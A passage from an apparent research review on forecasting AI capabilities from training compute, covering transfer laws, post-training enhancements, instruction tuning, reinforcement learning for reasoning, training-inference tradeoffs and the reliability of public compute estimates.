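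The researchers call this ossification, because the pre-trained parameters seem to adapt badly to the new data. They saw it only in small models, and better tuning might remove it, since they used settings chosen for training from scratch on text. The results for the smallest datasets are also uncertain, because training finished before the warmup did. The warmup lasted 3,000 steps, the same length Kaplan and colleagues had used.

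*An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) works with a different formula, in which the loss on the new task is

L = (G + A·p^(−α)) · f^(−β) + E.

Here p is the number of pre-training tokens plus one, f is the amount of fine-tuning data, and the other symbols are fitted constants. Without pre-training, p is 1 and the bracket equals G + A. The amount of data that would give the same loss without pre-training is therefore

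f′ = f · [(G + A)/(G + A·p^(−α))]^(1/β).

In this law, pre-training multiplies the data by a factor that does not depend on the amount of fine-tuning data and cannot exceed (1 + A/G)^(1/β). If A were three times G and β were 0.5, the limit would be 16, even with unlimited pre-training. In the 2021 law, the factor shrinks as fine-tuning data increases but grows without limit as models get larger. The two laws' estimates can therefore differ widely for a large model with little data for its task, which is the case developers usually care about. Hernandez and colleagues tested only transfer to Python, measured by next-token loss, and left exams, supervised tasks and reinforcement learning to later work.

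### Five kinds of enhancement on one scale

Transfer laws express savings in data, while Davidson and colleagues used the compute-equivalent gain to express the savings from a much wider set of methods in training compute. They sorted these post-training enhancements into five classes. Tool enhancements teach a model to use tools such as a search engine or a calculator. Prompting enhancements change the text the model receives, and scaffolding enhancements are programs that organize its work into steps or pass information between copies of it. The other two classes are methods for choosing among several candidate solutions and methods for producing better fine-tuning data.

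| Class | Example | Gain | One-off compute (share of pre-training) | Compute per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer, a model with five tools | Over 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting | Chain of thought | About 9 on some reasoning tests | None | 10 times |
| Scaffolding | LATS, an agent that searches a tree of possible actions | Over 10 on programming problems | None | 80 times |
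| Choice of solution | A verifier that picks from 100 solutions | Over 26 on mathematics problems | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Better data | Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers | Over 67 on hard mathematics, about 5 on easier tests | 10% | Unchanged |

Toolformer shows how most of the figures were obtained. It started from a model with about 6 billion parameters whose pre-training took 1.5 × 10²² FLOP. Teaching it to use a calculator, a calendar, a search engine, a translator and a question-answering system took about 10¹⁹ FLOP more. It then beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, arithmetic and dates. GPT-3 had used about 20 times the compute, so the gain on those tests is equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20-fold. On other questions it beat only a model with 7 times the compute, and the tools, including the translator, brought no significant improvement on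 translation.

A verifier is a copy of the model, fine-tuned to estimate whether a proposed solution is correct. A 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 model with a verifier solved more problems than a 175-billion-parameter one fine-tuned to write correct solutions. The method lowered the training requirement but used more compute per answer. For each answer, the small model wrote 100 solutions and the verifier rated them, which takes about 200 times the compute of writing one solution and about seven times the compute the large model used per answer.

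In a few cases Davidson and colleagues had to interpolate to estimate how much extra compute would match an improvement. For example, a verifier scored 8 points higher when people checked every step of the training solutions instead of only the final answer. A model with 200 times the compute had scored 20 points higher. If scores rise evenly with the logarithm of compute, an 8-point gain is equivalent to increasing compute by a factor of 200^(8/20), or about 8. The fine-tuning took only about 0.001% of pre-training compute, but people had to label 800,000 steps. At five seconds per step, the labeling would take over 1,000 hours, which the measure doesn't include.

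Most of the enhancements Davidson and colleagues surveyed had a gain above 5, and many were above 20. On the study's web page, they summarize the results as gains equivalent to 5 to 20 times more compute. The one-off compute required was typically below 1% of that used for pre-training, and sometimes below 0.01%. These figures describe GPT-3, PaLM (a Google model) and other models available by 2023, and don't automatically apply to a model whose developer has already built in such methods.

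Transfer may partly explain why a prompt can help so much. Hernandez and colleagues extended their formula to almost no fine-tuning data and estimated that a model of GPT-3's size, pre-trained only on text, starts out as if it had already been trained on 370 million characters of Python. Adding 300 characters of examples would multiply that amount by 2.8. They call this speculative because it extrapolates model size by two orders of magnitude and treats examples in a prompt like examples used for training. In Davidson's survey, adding solved examples to the prompt gave a gain above 26 on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, but only about 2 on two other tests.

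### How far to trust the gains

The estimated gain of 9 from chain-of-thought prompting, which has a model write out its reasoning before answering, held up poorly. It comes from Google's PaLM models, where the 62-billion-parameter version with chain-of-thought prompting beat the 540-billion-parameter version without it. Google had trained both on the same 780 billion tokens, far too few for the larger one. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, about five times more compute, divided well between model size and data, would have lowered the loss as much as moving from the smaller PaLM to the larger did. Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate on another developer's models, which were probably better balanced, and got gains between 1.2 and 2 on seven tests.

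On an eighth test, AQuA, the formula gave a meaningless gain of 0.05 because, without chain of thought, the larger of the two models compared scored lower than the smaller. Chain of thought still raised the larger model's score by over ten points.

The opposite error occurs when extra compute barely improves the baseline, because any improvement then looks equivalent to an enormous increase in compute. Minerva, the mathematics model in the table, is a version of PaLM fine-tuned on scientific papers. Davidson and colleagues fitted a straight line to PaLM's scores on hard mathematics and estimated a gain of 1.2 million for Minerva with majority voting, in which the model solves a problem many times and submits its most common answer. They considered such figures implausible. The same procedure gave gains of 6 and 12 on two easier tests.

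The choice of tests also raises the figures. Davidson and colleagues took each estimate from one paper, usually the one that introduced the method, and usually reported the highest gain on each test. People who propose a method tend to choose tests on which it does well, and to include a comparison with larger models when it favors their method. Each gain also applies only at one scale. Small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use tools, and chain of thought usually helped larger PaLM models more.

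Like gains from changes to architecture, these gains should not be expected to multiply. AlphaCode, a DeepMind system for programming contests, combined six techniques for a joint gain of about 6. With all six, a model of about a billion parameters solved 12.2% of problems instead of 6.7%, and two of the techniques accounted for nearly all of the increase. Davidson and colleagues suspect diminishing returns but found too few studies that report enhancements both alone and together. The forum post *Forecasting future gains due to post training enhancements* also concluded that the data were insufficient and made experiments on combinations a priority.

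Newer models still gain a lot from what developers do after pre-training, but how much depends on the task. In their 2026 study of attainable scores, Zhang and colleagues compared official base models, which have had no instruction tuning, with the best post-trained models built with the same pre-training compute. The base models came close to the best post-trained models on MMLU-Pro, which depends heavily on knowledge, but fell far short on competition mathematics and instruction following. Scaffolds also still mattered in 2025, when the best public scaffold nearly doubled the SWE-bench Verified score that Pimpale and colleagues got with their own. Neither comparison measures the gain in units of compute, so neither can directly update Davidson's figures.

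### Instruction tuning and human preference

A base model continues whatever text it receives, which is a different task from doing what the text asks. GPT-3 could often carry out a request if the user worded the prompt carefully, but did not reliably do so when simply told to. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, changed this in three steps. The resulting models, called InstructGPT, became the pattern for later assistants:

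1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with such answers.
2. Contractors ranked several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a separate reward model learned to predict which answer they would prefer.
3. Reinforcement learning on another 31,000 prompts trained the model to give answers that the reward model scored highly.

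Davidson and colleagues estimate the compute for all three at about 0.3% of pre-training compute. The contractors preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time, or 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples. On tasks such as summarizing, where an answer should contain only information from the source text, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

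Davidson and colleagues used the preference ratings to estimate a gain of more than 3,900, by far the largest lower bound in their survey. Fine-tuning on written answers helped more than making the model 30 times larger, and the later training on preferences helped more than making it another 130 times larger, for a combined factor of 3,900. This implies that GPT-3 would need five trillion parameters to please people as much as the 1.3-billion-parameter model did, but nobody had trained one that large to check. Davidson and colleagues also consider the figure too optimistic because the model was trained for exactly what the ratings measure.

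InstructGPT showed little or no improvement over GPT-3 on standard language tests, except a few that measured summarization and truthfulness. It did worse on some, including reading comprehension and translation from French, until Ouyang and colleagues mixed ordinary pre-training updates into the last stage of training. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) gives a clear example of a skill that preference training did not supply. The researchers measured how often models could remove offensive words from a sentence by following written feedback.

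| Approximate parameters | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 1.3 billion | 1.1% | 2.5% |
| 6.7 billion | 8.7% | 5.4% |
| 175 billion | 38.5% | 35.6% |

Performance depended almost entirely on model size, and the small InstructGPT performed far worse than the large GPT-3. Preference training had greatly reduced the compute needed to produce answers people like, but it had barely changed the compute needed for this skill. A forecast of the compute needed to satisfy users' preferences can therefore be far too low for a task that requires correct answers.

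### Training for the test task

Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on two public collections of language tasks written as instructions. The contractors preferred InstructGPT to both of the resulting models, because users mainly asked for open-ended writing and rarely asked the kinds of questions found in standard tests. Conversely, a developer who includes test-like questions in training can raise a model's test scores without improving much else.

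Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, examined how much of the apparent progress in base models comes from this. They distinguish it from cheating: the models need not have seen the test's own questions, only similar ones, or text that the developer selected because it raised test scores. They evaluated 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters and fitted the formula

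score = r + a·max(0, log C − c) + θ·M.

The score stays at r, the chance level, until the logarithm of compute reaches c, and then rises steadily. M is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for earlier ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal compute. This lead was 7 points on MMLU and 19 points on GSM8K, a test of mathematics word problems. On the MMLU curve that Bhagia and colleagues fitted, a 7-point gain near a score of 55% takes about 12 times the compute, though that curve describes a different question format.

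The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The newer models' lead fell to half a point on both tests, which is not statistically significant, because the older models gained far more from the fine-tuning. Some of the older models had scored no better than chance before it.

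That alone doesn't prove that newer models had trained more on the test tasks, because developers keep most of their training data secret, but two further experiments strengthen the case. Fine-tuning only some of the older models put them ahead of the rest by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, much like the newer models' lead, and further fine-tuning of both groups removed the gap. The team also tested models on ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag in the two formats that Bhagia and colleagues had compared. Newer and older models did about equally well when scored by the probability of each answer, but the newer ones led by 11 or 12 points when they had to name a letter. Memorized answers should have helped in both formats, so the newer models had probably become better at multiple choice rather than more knowledgeable.

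Fine-tuning the older models on 64,000 examples also lowered the amount of pre-training at which their MMLU scores started to rise, from 1.3 × 10²² FLOP to 5.6 × 10²⁰, a factor of about 23. After fine-tuning, scores followed a straight line against the logarithm of compute much more closely. Schaeffer and colleagues had suggested that such jumps would disappear with a smoother measure, but the jump on MMLU remained with one that they recommended.

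Arguably, these gains are real, because fitting a model to a task lowers that task's training requirement. If the task is to answer multiple-choice questions by letter, fine-tuning does cut the compute needed to beat chance 23-fold. Fine-tuning itself takes very little compute. At about 300 tokens per example, fine-tuning a 410-million-parameter model on 64,000 examples takes roughly 5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, a ten-thousandth of the pre-training compute at which scores begin to rise after fine-tuning. Someone who needs a specialized model should plan on fine-tuning, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues accept that specialist models may be preferable for some purposes, such as annotating legal texts.

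The reply is right about the task, but if older models can reach the same scores after a little fine-tuning, the newer models' lead is not evidence of more efficient pre-training. With equal fine-tuning, the best scores at each level of compute had improved since November 2023 by only about a sixth as much as without it. These results cover models up to 2024, and Zhang and colleagues found that the best mathematics scores of post-trained models kept rising afterwards at fixed pre-training compute. Better pre-training or better post-training could explain that rise equally well, and separating their effects would require giving old and new base models the same post-training. Until someone does that, a forecaster who lowers an estimate for both the newer models' apparent efficiency and the benefit of fine-tuning risks counting part of the same gain twice.

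## Reasoning training and the trade between training and inference

Fine-tuning needs someone to supply good answers, but since 2024 developers have relied increasingly on a kind of reinforcement learning that needs only a way to check answers. The model writes its own solutions to problems in mathematics or programming, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Reasoning models, of which OpenAI's o1 was the first, are trained this way and write long chains of reasoning before they answer. On some tests they match models that used about ten times as much pre-training compute, but they use far more compute per answer.

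### Learning from checked answers

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe a typical version of the method. One training step goes as follows:

1. The model writes 16 solutions to each of 48 problems.
2. A program gives each solution a score of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For programming problems, it runs the code on a set of tests.
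3. For each problem, the program subtracts the average of the 16 scores from each score. If 4 of the 16 solutions are right, the right ones get 0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25.
4. The update makes every token of a solution more likely if this difference is positive and less likely if it is negative. A cap keeps a few tokens from dominating the update.

If all 16 solutions are wrong, or all 16 are right, every difference in step 3 is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method therefore needs a base model that already succeeds sometimes.

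A model that solves a problem in 10% of attempts needs 10 samples per success on average, and one that solves it in 0.1% of attempts needs 1,000. At the higher rate, 81% of groups of 16 samples contain at least one success, compared with only 1.6% at the lower rate, where a batch of 48 problems would usually contain at most one useful problem. A model with 8 billion parameters that writes 10,000 tokens per solution uses 1.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP to generate each sample, so one success takes an average of 1.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP at the higher rate and 1.6 × 10¹⁷ at the lower one.

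Developers can raise a low starting success rate by first fine-tuning on solutions written by people. The essay *The data black hole at the center of AI* describes reinforcement learning as a way of turning compute into training data, and argues that it needs huge amounts of expert work in every field to get started. That work is part of what it takes to train a skill, but it isn't included in the skill's training compute.

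### How scores rise with reinforcement learning

Khatri and colleagues fitted an S-shaped law to the share R of new problems that a model solves after reinforcement learning with compute C:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

R₀ is the score at the start and A is the ceiling, the score that the curve approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute that yields half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the score rises. Solving for C gives the requirement for a target score:

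C = C_mid · ((R − R₀)/(A − R))^(1/B).

If B is 2, which is close to the value for the team's best recipe, reaching 90% of the possible gain takes 3 times C_mid and reaching 99% takes 10 times. The recipe cannot reach scores above A with any training budget.

The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one chip working for an hour). Most experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and tested it on 1,000 problems held out from the same collection. Computing the network's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, because the programs that generate text and those that train the model otherwise compute slightly different token probabilities. A different loss formula, larger batches, longer solutions and a larger model also raised it. Longer solutions and larger batches slowed progress at first, so a short trial would have made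 the worse option look better.

Other choices, such as how to average the loss over solutions or rescale the scores, mainly changed the speed. PipelineRL, in which the model keeps generating solutions while training continues, also mainly changed the speed. Much of its gain comes from reducing the time chips sit idle, so it lowers GPU-hours more clearly than FLOP.

Whether a choice changes the ceiling or mainly the speed depends on the rest of the recipe. When the researchers reversed one choice at a time in their finished recipe, ScaleRL, most versions reached a similar ceiling. Even the precision fix made little difference in this test, although it still helped a larger mixture-of-experts model. In a separate test, dropping problems that the model already solved at least 90% of the time raised the ceiling, but the paper's summary lists such curriculum changes among those that mainly affect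 speed.

For stable recipes, early points predicted later ones well. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the longest run closely matched its scores up to 100,000, and one fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours of the mixture-of-experts run stayed accurate up to 45,000. These extrapolations cover only a factor of two or three, on problems like those used in training. Three repeated runs gave ceilings within about 0.02 of each other, but near the ceiling even a difference that small can greatly change the estimated compute. Suppose a model starts at 0.30 and B is 2. Reaching a score of 0.58 takes 3.1 times C_mid if the ceiling is 0.61, 5.3 times if it is 0.59, and 2.4 times if it is 0.63.

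Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) later tested the law on other tasks in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps, fitted curves to its scores, and then continued to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. They compared the S-shaped law with a simpler one in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. Both fitted the first 200 steps almost perfectly. Afterwards, the run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the simpler law, while the run on mathematics and code flattened as the S-shaped law predicted. Forecasts were good for mathematics and less reliable for programming and planning. They also showed that, in a simplified model of training, both laws approximate the true curve over a limited range. A good fit to part of a run therefore can't establish that there is a ceiling, or where it lies.

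### What pre-training contributes

Khatri's law describes one base model at a time. To find out how the base model affects the curve, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* used chess, which made it affordable to vary both stages. The researchers pre-trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on lines of possible moves, and then used reinforcement learning on puzzles with one correct solution. Across 36 combinations of pre-training and reinforcement learning, they fitted

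score = f(L) + g(N, T) · (log₁₀ C − 20),

where L is the pre-training loss, N the model size, T the number of pre-training tokens and C the reinforcement-learning compute. The function f gives the score at 10²⁰ FLOP of reinforcement learning, and g gives the gain from each further factor of ten. Models with lower pre-training loss almost always scored higher after reinforcement learning (a rank correlation of 0.99 at 10²⁰ FLOP). Models that had seen more tokens also improved faster.

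The law can be used to divide a budget between pre-training and reinforcement learning. At small budgets, nearly all of it should go to pre-training, because reinforcement learning achieves little when it starts from a weak model. For a 20-million-parameter model, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. On a simulated frontier across model sizes, the best share rose from about 20% at 50 million parameters to 28% at 680 million.

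These percentages may not carry over to language models. DeepSeek, for example, trained R1-Zero with only 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, according to Khatri and colleagues. The link to pre-training loss has some support outside chess, since the same pattern appeared in 14 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text. For a game-playing agent, *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* found that the best model size, batch size and learning rate all follow power laws in compute.

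### The gain from the first reasoning models

Ho and Berg, in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), estimated how much pre-training reasoning training was worth. They fitted an S-curve to the scores of OpenAI's earlier GPT models against pre-training compute, and read off the compute at which the curve reached o1's score. They divided this by the compute of GPT-4o, the model from which OpenAI probably built o1, to get the compute-equivalent gain. The gain was a factor of about 9 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. It was on the order of 10 on difficult problems from MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, and on a mock version of the AIME, a mathematics contest.

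A second estimate treats Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet as Claude 3.5 Sonnet plus reasoning training. The gains ranged from factors of 1 to 100, again centered on about 10. Claude 3.7 can answer with or without extended thinking, so this comparison also separates the effect of training from that of longer answers. Each contributed a factor of roughly 3, about half the gain on a logarithmic scale.

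Few models had both known compute and comparable scores, and the pairings are guesses about what the companies did. The curve also includes the effect of earlier improvements to pre-training, which makes extra compute look more effective than it is and probably lowers the estimated gain. A tenfold gain is a reasonable order of magnitude for these tests, but the factor of 9 is too uncertain to treat as a measurement in calculations.

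On some tasks the gain was close to 1. OpenAI reportedly found minimal improvement in personal writing and text editing, and reasoning models barely beat other models on a creative-writing test or on GeoBench, which asks where a photograph was taken. Scores showed essentially no improvement on about 10% of the tests that Ho and Berg checked, but rose by more than 5 percentage points on most of the others. Mathematics and programming are easier to train on because their answers are easy to check, though scores on a test of open-ended creativity also improved. Popular tests tend to have checkable answers, so the 10% may understate the share of real work that gains little.

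Progress over time shows a similar pattern. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best score on its index of many tests rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared, and by about 15 points a year afterwards. But Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that the speed-up was concentrated in mathematics and programming. Scores on WeirdML, a test that allows only five attempts at writing working code and no outside tools, showed no speed-up, although there was only about a year of earlier data.

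### Exchanging training compute for inference compute

Extended thinking is one of several ways to improve a model's performance by spending more compute on each answer. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, measured how far each technique lets a developer trade training compute against inference compute at equal performance. The factors below are the largest they found.

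| Technique | Evidence from | Change in training compute | Opposite change in inference compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a smaller model on more data | Language | 16 times | 5 times |
| Pruning (removing the least important parameters) | Images | About 10 times | About 10 times |
| Tree search over possible moves | The board game Hex | 40 times | 40 times |
| Many samples, cheap to check | Programming | 1,000 times | 1 million times |
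| Many samples, expensive to check | Programming | 10 times | 28 times |

A developer can expect to need 10 to 100 times as much training compute to cut inference compute tenfold, and 10 to 100 times as much compute per answer to cut training compute about tenfold.

The top row follows from the Chinchilla law. With the corrected constants, a model a fifth of the compute-optimal size needs about 14 times the training compute to reach the same loss, close to the published figure of 16. A model less than about a seventh of the optimal size can't reach that loss, however much text it is trained on. Cutting inference compute tenfold therefore also requires another technique, such as pruning, which repeatedly removes a share of the parameters and retrains the rest. Removing 20% of the remaining parameters per round until 10% of the original number are left takes about 4.5 times the original training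 compute.

Repeated sampling allows by far the largest trade between training and inference compute, but only where a program can recognize a correct answer. A model that succeeds in 0.1% of attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts. Without a way to identify a correct attempt, most of that benefit disappears. Tree search has a different limit. In Hex, less compute could be traded as play approached perfection, where a larger network alone no longer helped.

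These savings don't simply multiply either, and Villalobos and Atkinson expected combinations of techniques to save at most a factor of 100 to 1,000.

The Claude estimates fit the general rule fairly well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, and extended thinking multiplied this by another 10 to 20. Together, training and extended thinking gave a gain equivalent to about 10 times the training compute, with 20 to 60 times as many tokens per answer. Training alone gave a factor of about 3 with only two to three times the tokens, which is a much better tradeoff.

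A training requirement for a reasoning task is therefore incomplete without an inference budget. A model that can use 50,000 tokens per answer needs much less training compute to score 60% on GPQA than one limited to 500. A full statement of the requirement would also include how many attempts the model gets and who or what selects among them.

The combination of training and inference that uses the least compute depends on how much people will use the model. Villalobos and Atkinson note that the compute for a single inference, or one pass through the network, is usually close to the square root of the training compute. For a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, that is about 10¹² FLOP per token. Training with a tenth of the compute and using 28 times as much per answer would save compute overall for up to about 33 million answers, if the larger model would have written 1,000 tokens for each (33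 billion tokens in total). A popular product would soon pass that number, but a research group testing what a model can do may never reach it. Villalobos and Atkinson therefore expected companies to release versions that need little compute to run, and to keep more capable, compute-intensive uses of the same models for themselves or a few customers.

### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI's models show how these exchanges can change a company's plans. Training compute had grown roughly a hundredfold between GPT generations, but GPT-5 broke that pattern. It probably used even less than GPT-4.5, released shortly before it, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025).

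Until about September 2024, most language models used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. In Epoch AI's illustration, GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. If reasoning training can make up for a tenfold cut in pre-training, the same performance costs $22 million instead of $202 million, or about a ninth as much. These are round numbers meant to show the size of the effect, and OpenAI has not confirmed them.

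This explains why a smaller run could be enough, but not why OpenAI didn't apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. According to Epoch AI, larger models take longer to run in the training exercises, scaling up needs many experiments and much new data, and competition left little time. The comparison covers only the final training runs. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 as a whole probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 did.

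Epoch AI expected the saving to be temporary. It cites an estimate that developers could increase reasoning post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that starts at 1% of pre-training compute would equal it after eight months, and tripling post-training would then add far more to the total budget than it did at the start. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5.

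### New abilities or more reliable ones

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve new problems or makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes. The usual test is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a base model can solve 90 of 100 problems, each in 5% of attempts, and a trained model can solve only 70, but each in 80% of attempts. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves about 56 problems and the base model solves 4 or 5. With 100 attempts per problem, the base model solves nearly all of its 90, while the trained model stays at 70.

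In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in practice when they compared open models, mainly from the Qwen family, with versions that others had trained by reinforcement learning. The trained versions did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. The researchers concluded that the base model limits what such training can achieve. In contrast, distillation from a stronger model widened the range of problems solved.

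Lucky guesses could produce the same result, because a model given many attempts may reach a right answer by wrong reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems the models had solved in GSM8K, a set of math word problems. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. According to Cheng and colleagues, Wen and colleagues later replied that grading the reasoning as well as the final answer can change the comparison. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for an unusually long time and reported that it found solutions beyond its base model's range.

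Cheng and colleagues' own experiments produced both outcomes. After training on mathematics, their Qwen model usually solved fewer mathematics problems within 1,024 attempts than the base model did. But on BoxNet, a planning task at which the base model rarely succeeded, the score rose from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024. Adding programming problems to the training data reversed the direction of the change on one programming test.

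They also compared the strategies in 16 solutions from each model to each of 240 questions. The trained model used fewer strategies per question (2.66 on average, compared with 3.24), but 12.7% of its solutions used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 solutions. On one programming question, all 16 of the base model's solutions compared pairs of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's 16 used a faster binary search. A sample of 16 can't show that the base model would never use binary search. The strategy counts also depend on how another language model sorted the solutions.

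In chess, researchers could calculate the probability that a model gave to every move. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it also raised some correct moves from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but in other positions it made wrong moves more likely. It barely changed the share of puzzles that larger models solved within 16 attempts. Spending the same compute on more pre-training often raised that share more.

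Most of the evidence suggests that reasoning training mainly improves reliability. After BoxNet, it is harder to argue that the base model strictly limits what the trained model can solve, unless the base model is allowed more than 1,024 attempts. As Yue and colleagues acknowledge, even random text would contain a solution given enough attempts, so the answer depends on the number allowed, k. An estimate of required training should use a k that matches the intended use. Training helps a great deal when the first answer must be right, whether or not the ability is new, but a user who can check answers automatically may do as well by sampling the base model many times.

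### How much a right-or-wrong score teaches

The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that reinforcement learning yields too little information per FLOP to keep scaling as pre-training did. A right-or-wrong score carries at most one bit, and it arrives only after the model has written a whole solution. At a success rate of 10%, the score carries 0.47 bits on average, and at 0.1% only 0.011. In pre-training, 10,000 tokens of text carry about 29,000 bits at a loss of 2.0 nats per token, and learning from them takes less compute than generating a solution of the same length and learning from it.

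That comparison exaggerates the difference, because no model can learn to predict most of those bits. The reducible part of the loss, about 0.18 in the corrected Chinchilla fit, comes to 2,600 bits. The gap is still more than a thousandfold, and it widens as tasks get longer, which adds to the problem of horizon length.

Some bits are also more useful than others. Most of what a model learns from web text is unrelated to solving equations, whereas each checked solution is directly relevant to the task and to the mistakes the model currently makes. Early results support this. Ho and Berg estimate that the reasoning models they studied used less than 20% more training compute than their predecessors, yet improved about as much as they would have from a tenfold increase in pre-training.

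Those gains came while reinforcement learning was a small part of the training budget, so they don't show what happens when it grows as large as pre-training. Khatri and colleagues found steady improvement up to 100,000 GPU-hours, but along a curve that flattens. In the chess study, by contrast, the best share for reinforcement learning kept rising with the budget, though the models were small and the puzzles short. For the largest models, Epoch AI considers the public data on post-training compute too sparse even to estimate how fast it has grown. The evidence supports Ord's point that this kind of training takes a lot of compute for what it teaches, but it doesn't yet show a budget beyond which more of it isn't worthwhile.

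Developers can also get more information from each solution by scoring its intermediate steps. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) describes scores for final outcomes as weak but requiring little compute, and notes that models which judge each step add inference compute. Step-by-step scoring therefore lowers the training requirement only if generating fewer solutions saves more compute than judging the steps uses.

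## Public data on which predictions can be checked

A forecast that a model will need 10²⁴ FLOP to score 60% on a test can fail because the scaling law behind it was wrong or because the figures used to check it were wrong. To tell which, a tester has to know how much compute and what data the developer used to train the model. The developer should not have trained the model for that test, and the forecaster has to record the forecast before anyone knows the result. Almost no public data meet all four conditions.

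Researchers most often relax the last one. Pimpale and colleagues, for example, predicted scores that were already public. This backtesting is useful, but a researcher who tries several formulas and keeps the most accurate one has partly fitted it to the known scores. OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's programming ability was a stricter test, because the company registered it before training ended. Outsiders can't repeat that check, since OpenAI has never published GPT-4's training compute.

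### Epoch's database of models

The database on Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page is the largest public collection, covering over 3,700 machine learning models from 1950 to November 2026. Most of its compute figures are estimates, and Epoch AI's guide describes two ways to make them.

If a developer has published a model's parameter count and number of training tokens, the 6ND rule is enough to estimate its training compute. OLMo 2 13B, the larger of Bhagia and colleagues' two target models, has 13 billion parameters and was trained on about 5 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

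If those numbers are missing, the estimate can start from the hardware:

C = chips × seconds × peak operations per second × utilization.

Utilization is the share of their peak speed that chips sustain, which is well below 100% because they spend time waiting for data. "Attention Is All You Need" (2017) reports training the Transformer on eight Nvidia P100 chips for three and a half days. At their peak speed of 9.5 × 10¹² operations a second each, the chips could have performed 2.3 × 10¹⁹ operations. Epoch AI's direct count is about 7 × 10¹⁸, so utilization was probably about 30%. Someone without the direct count would have to guess the utilization, and guesses of 20% and 50% would give estimates of 4.6 × 10¹⁸ and 1.1 × 10¹⁹ operations.

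Errors in estimated training compute are small for a fully documented model and can be large for a closed one. If an outsider's guesses for parameters and tokens could each be wrong by a factor of 3, and the two errors are independent, the compute estimate could be wrong by a factor of about 5. On the MMLU curve from the ladder study, an error of that size shifts the predicted score by about 4 points. That is as large as the study's average error, so a check based on such an estimate couldn't distinguish a good scaling law from a mediocre one.

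Random errors in the compute figures also make a fitted slope too shallow. If the true budgets in a sample have a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, and the errors have a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude, the slope is about 20% too low. The forecaster would then overestimate how much compute a higher score takes.

For the strongest closed models of 2026, outsiders mostly lack the inputs for either method, and knowing what a company spends doesn't help much. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, wrote in December that people tend to overestimate the compute behind its models. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, he said that most Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each, and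 many took far less. These include some that were the most capable available.

At an assumed price of $2 an hour for a chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $140 million, or less than 2% of that quarter's spending. An outsider who assumed that the final run took a tenth of the budget would be far off. McCandlish's statement gives only an upper limit for most of the models. That is enough to refute a claim that their abilities require 10²⁷ FLOP, but not to show whether 10²⁵ would have been enough.

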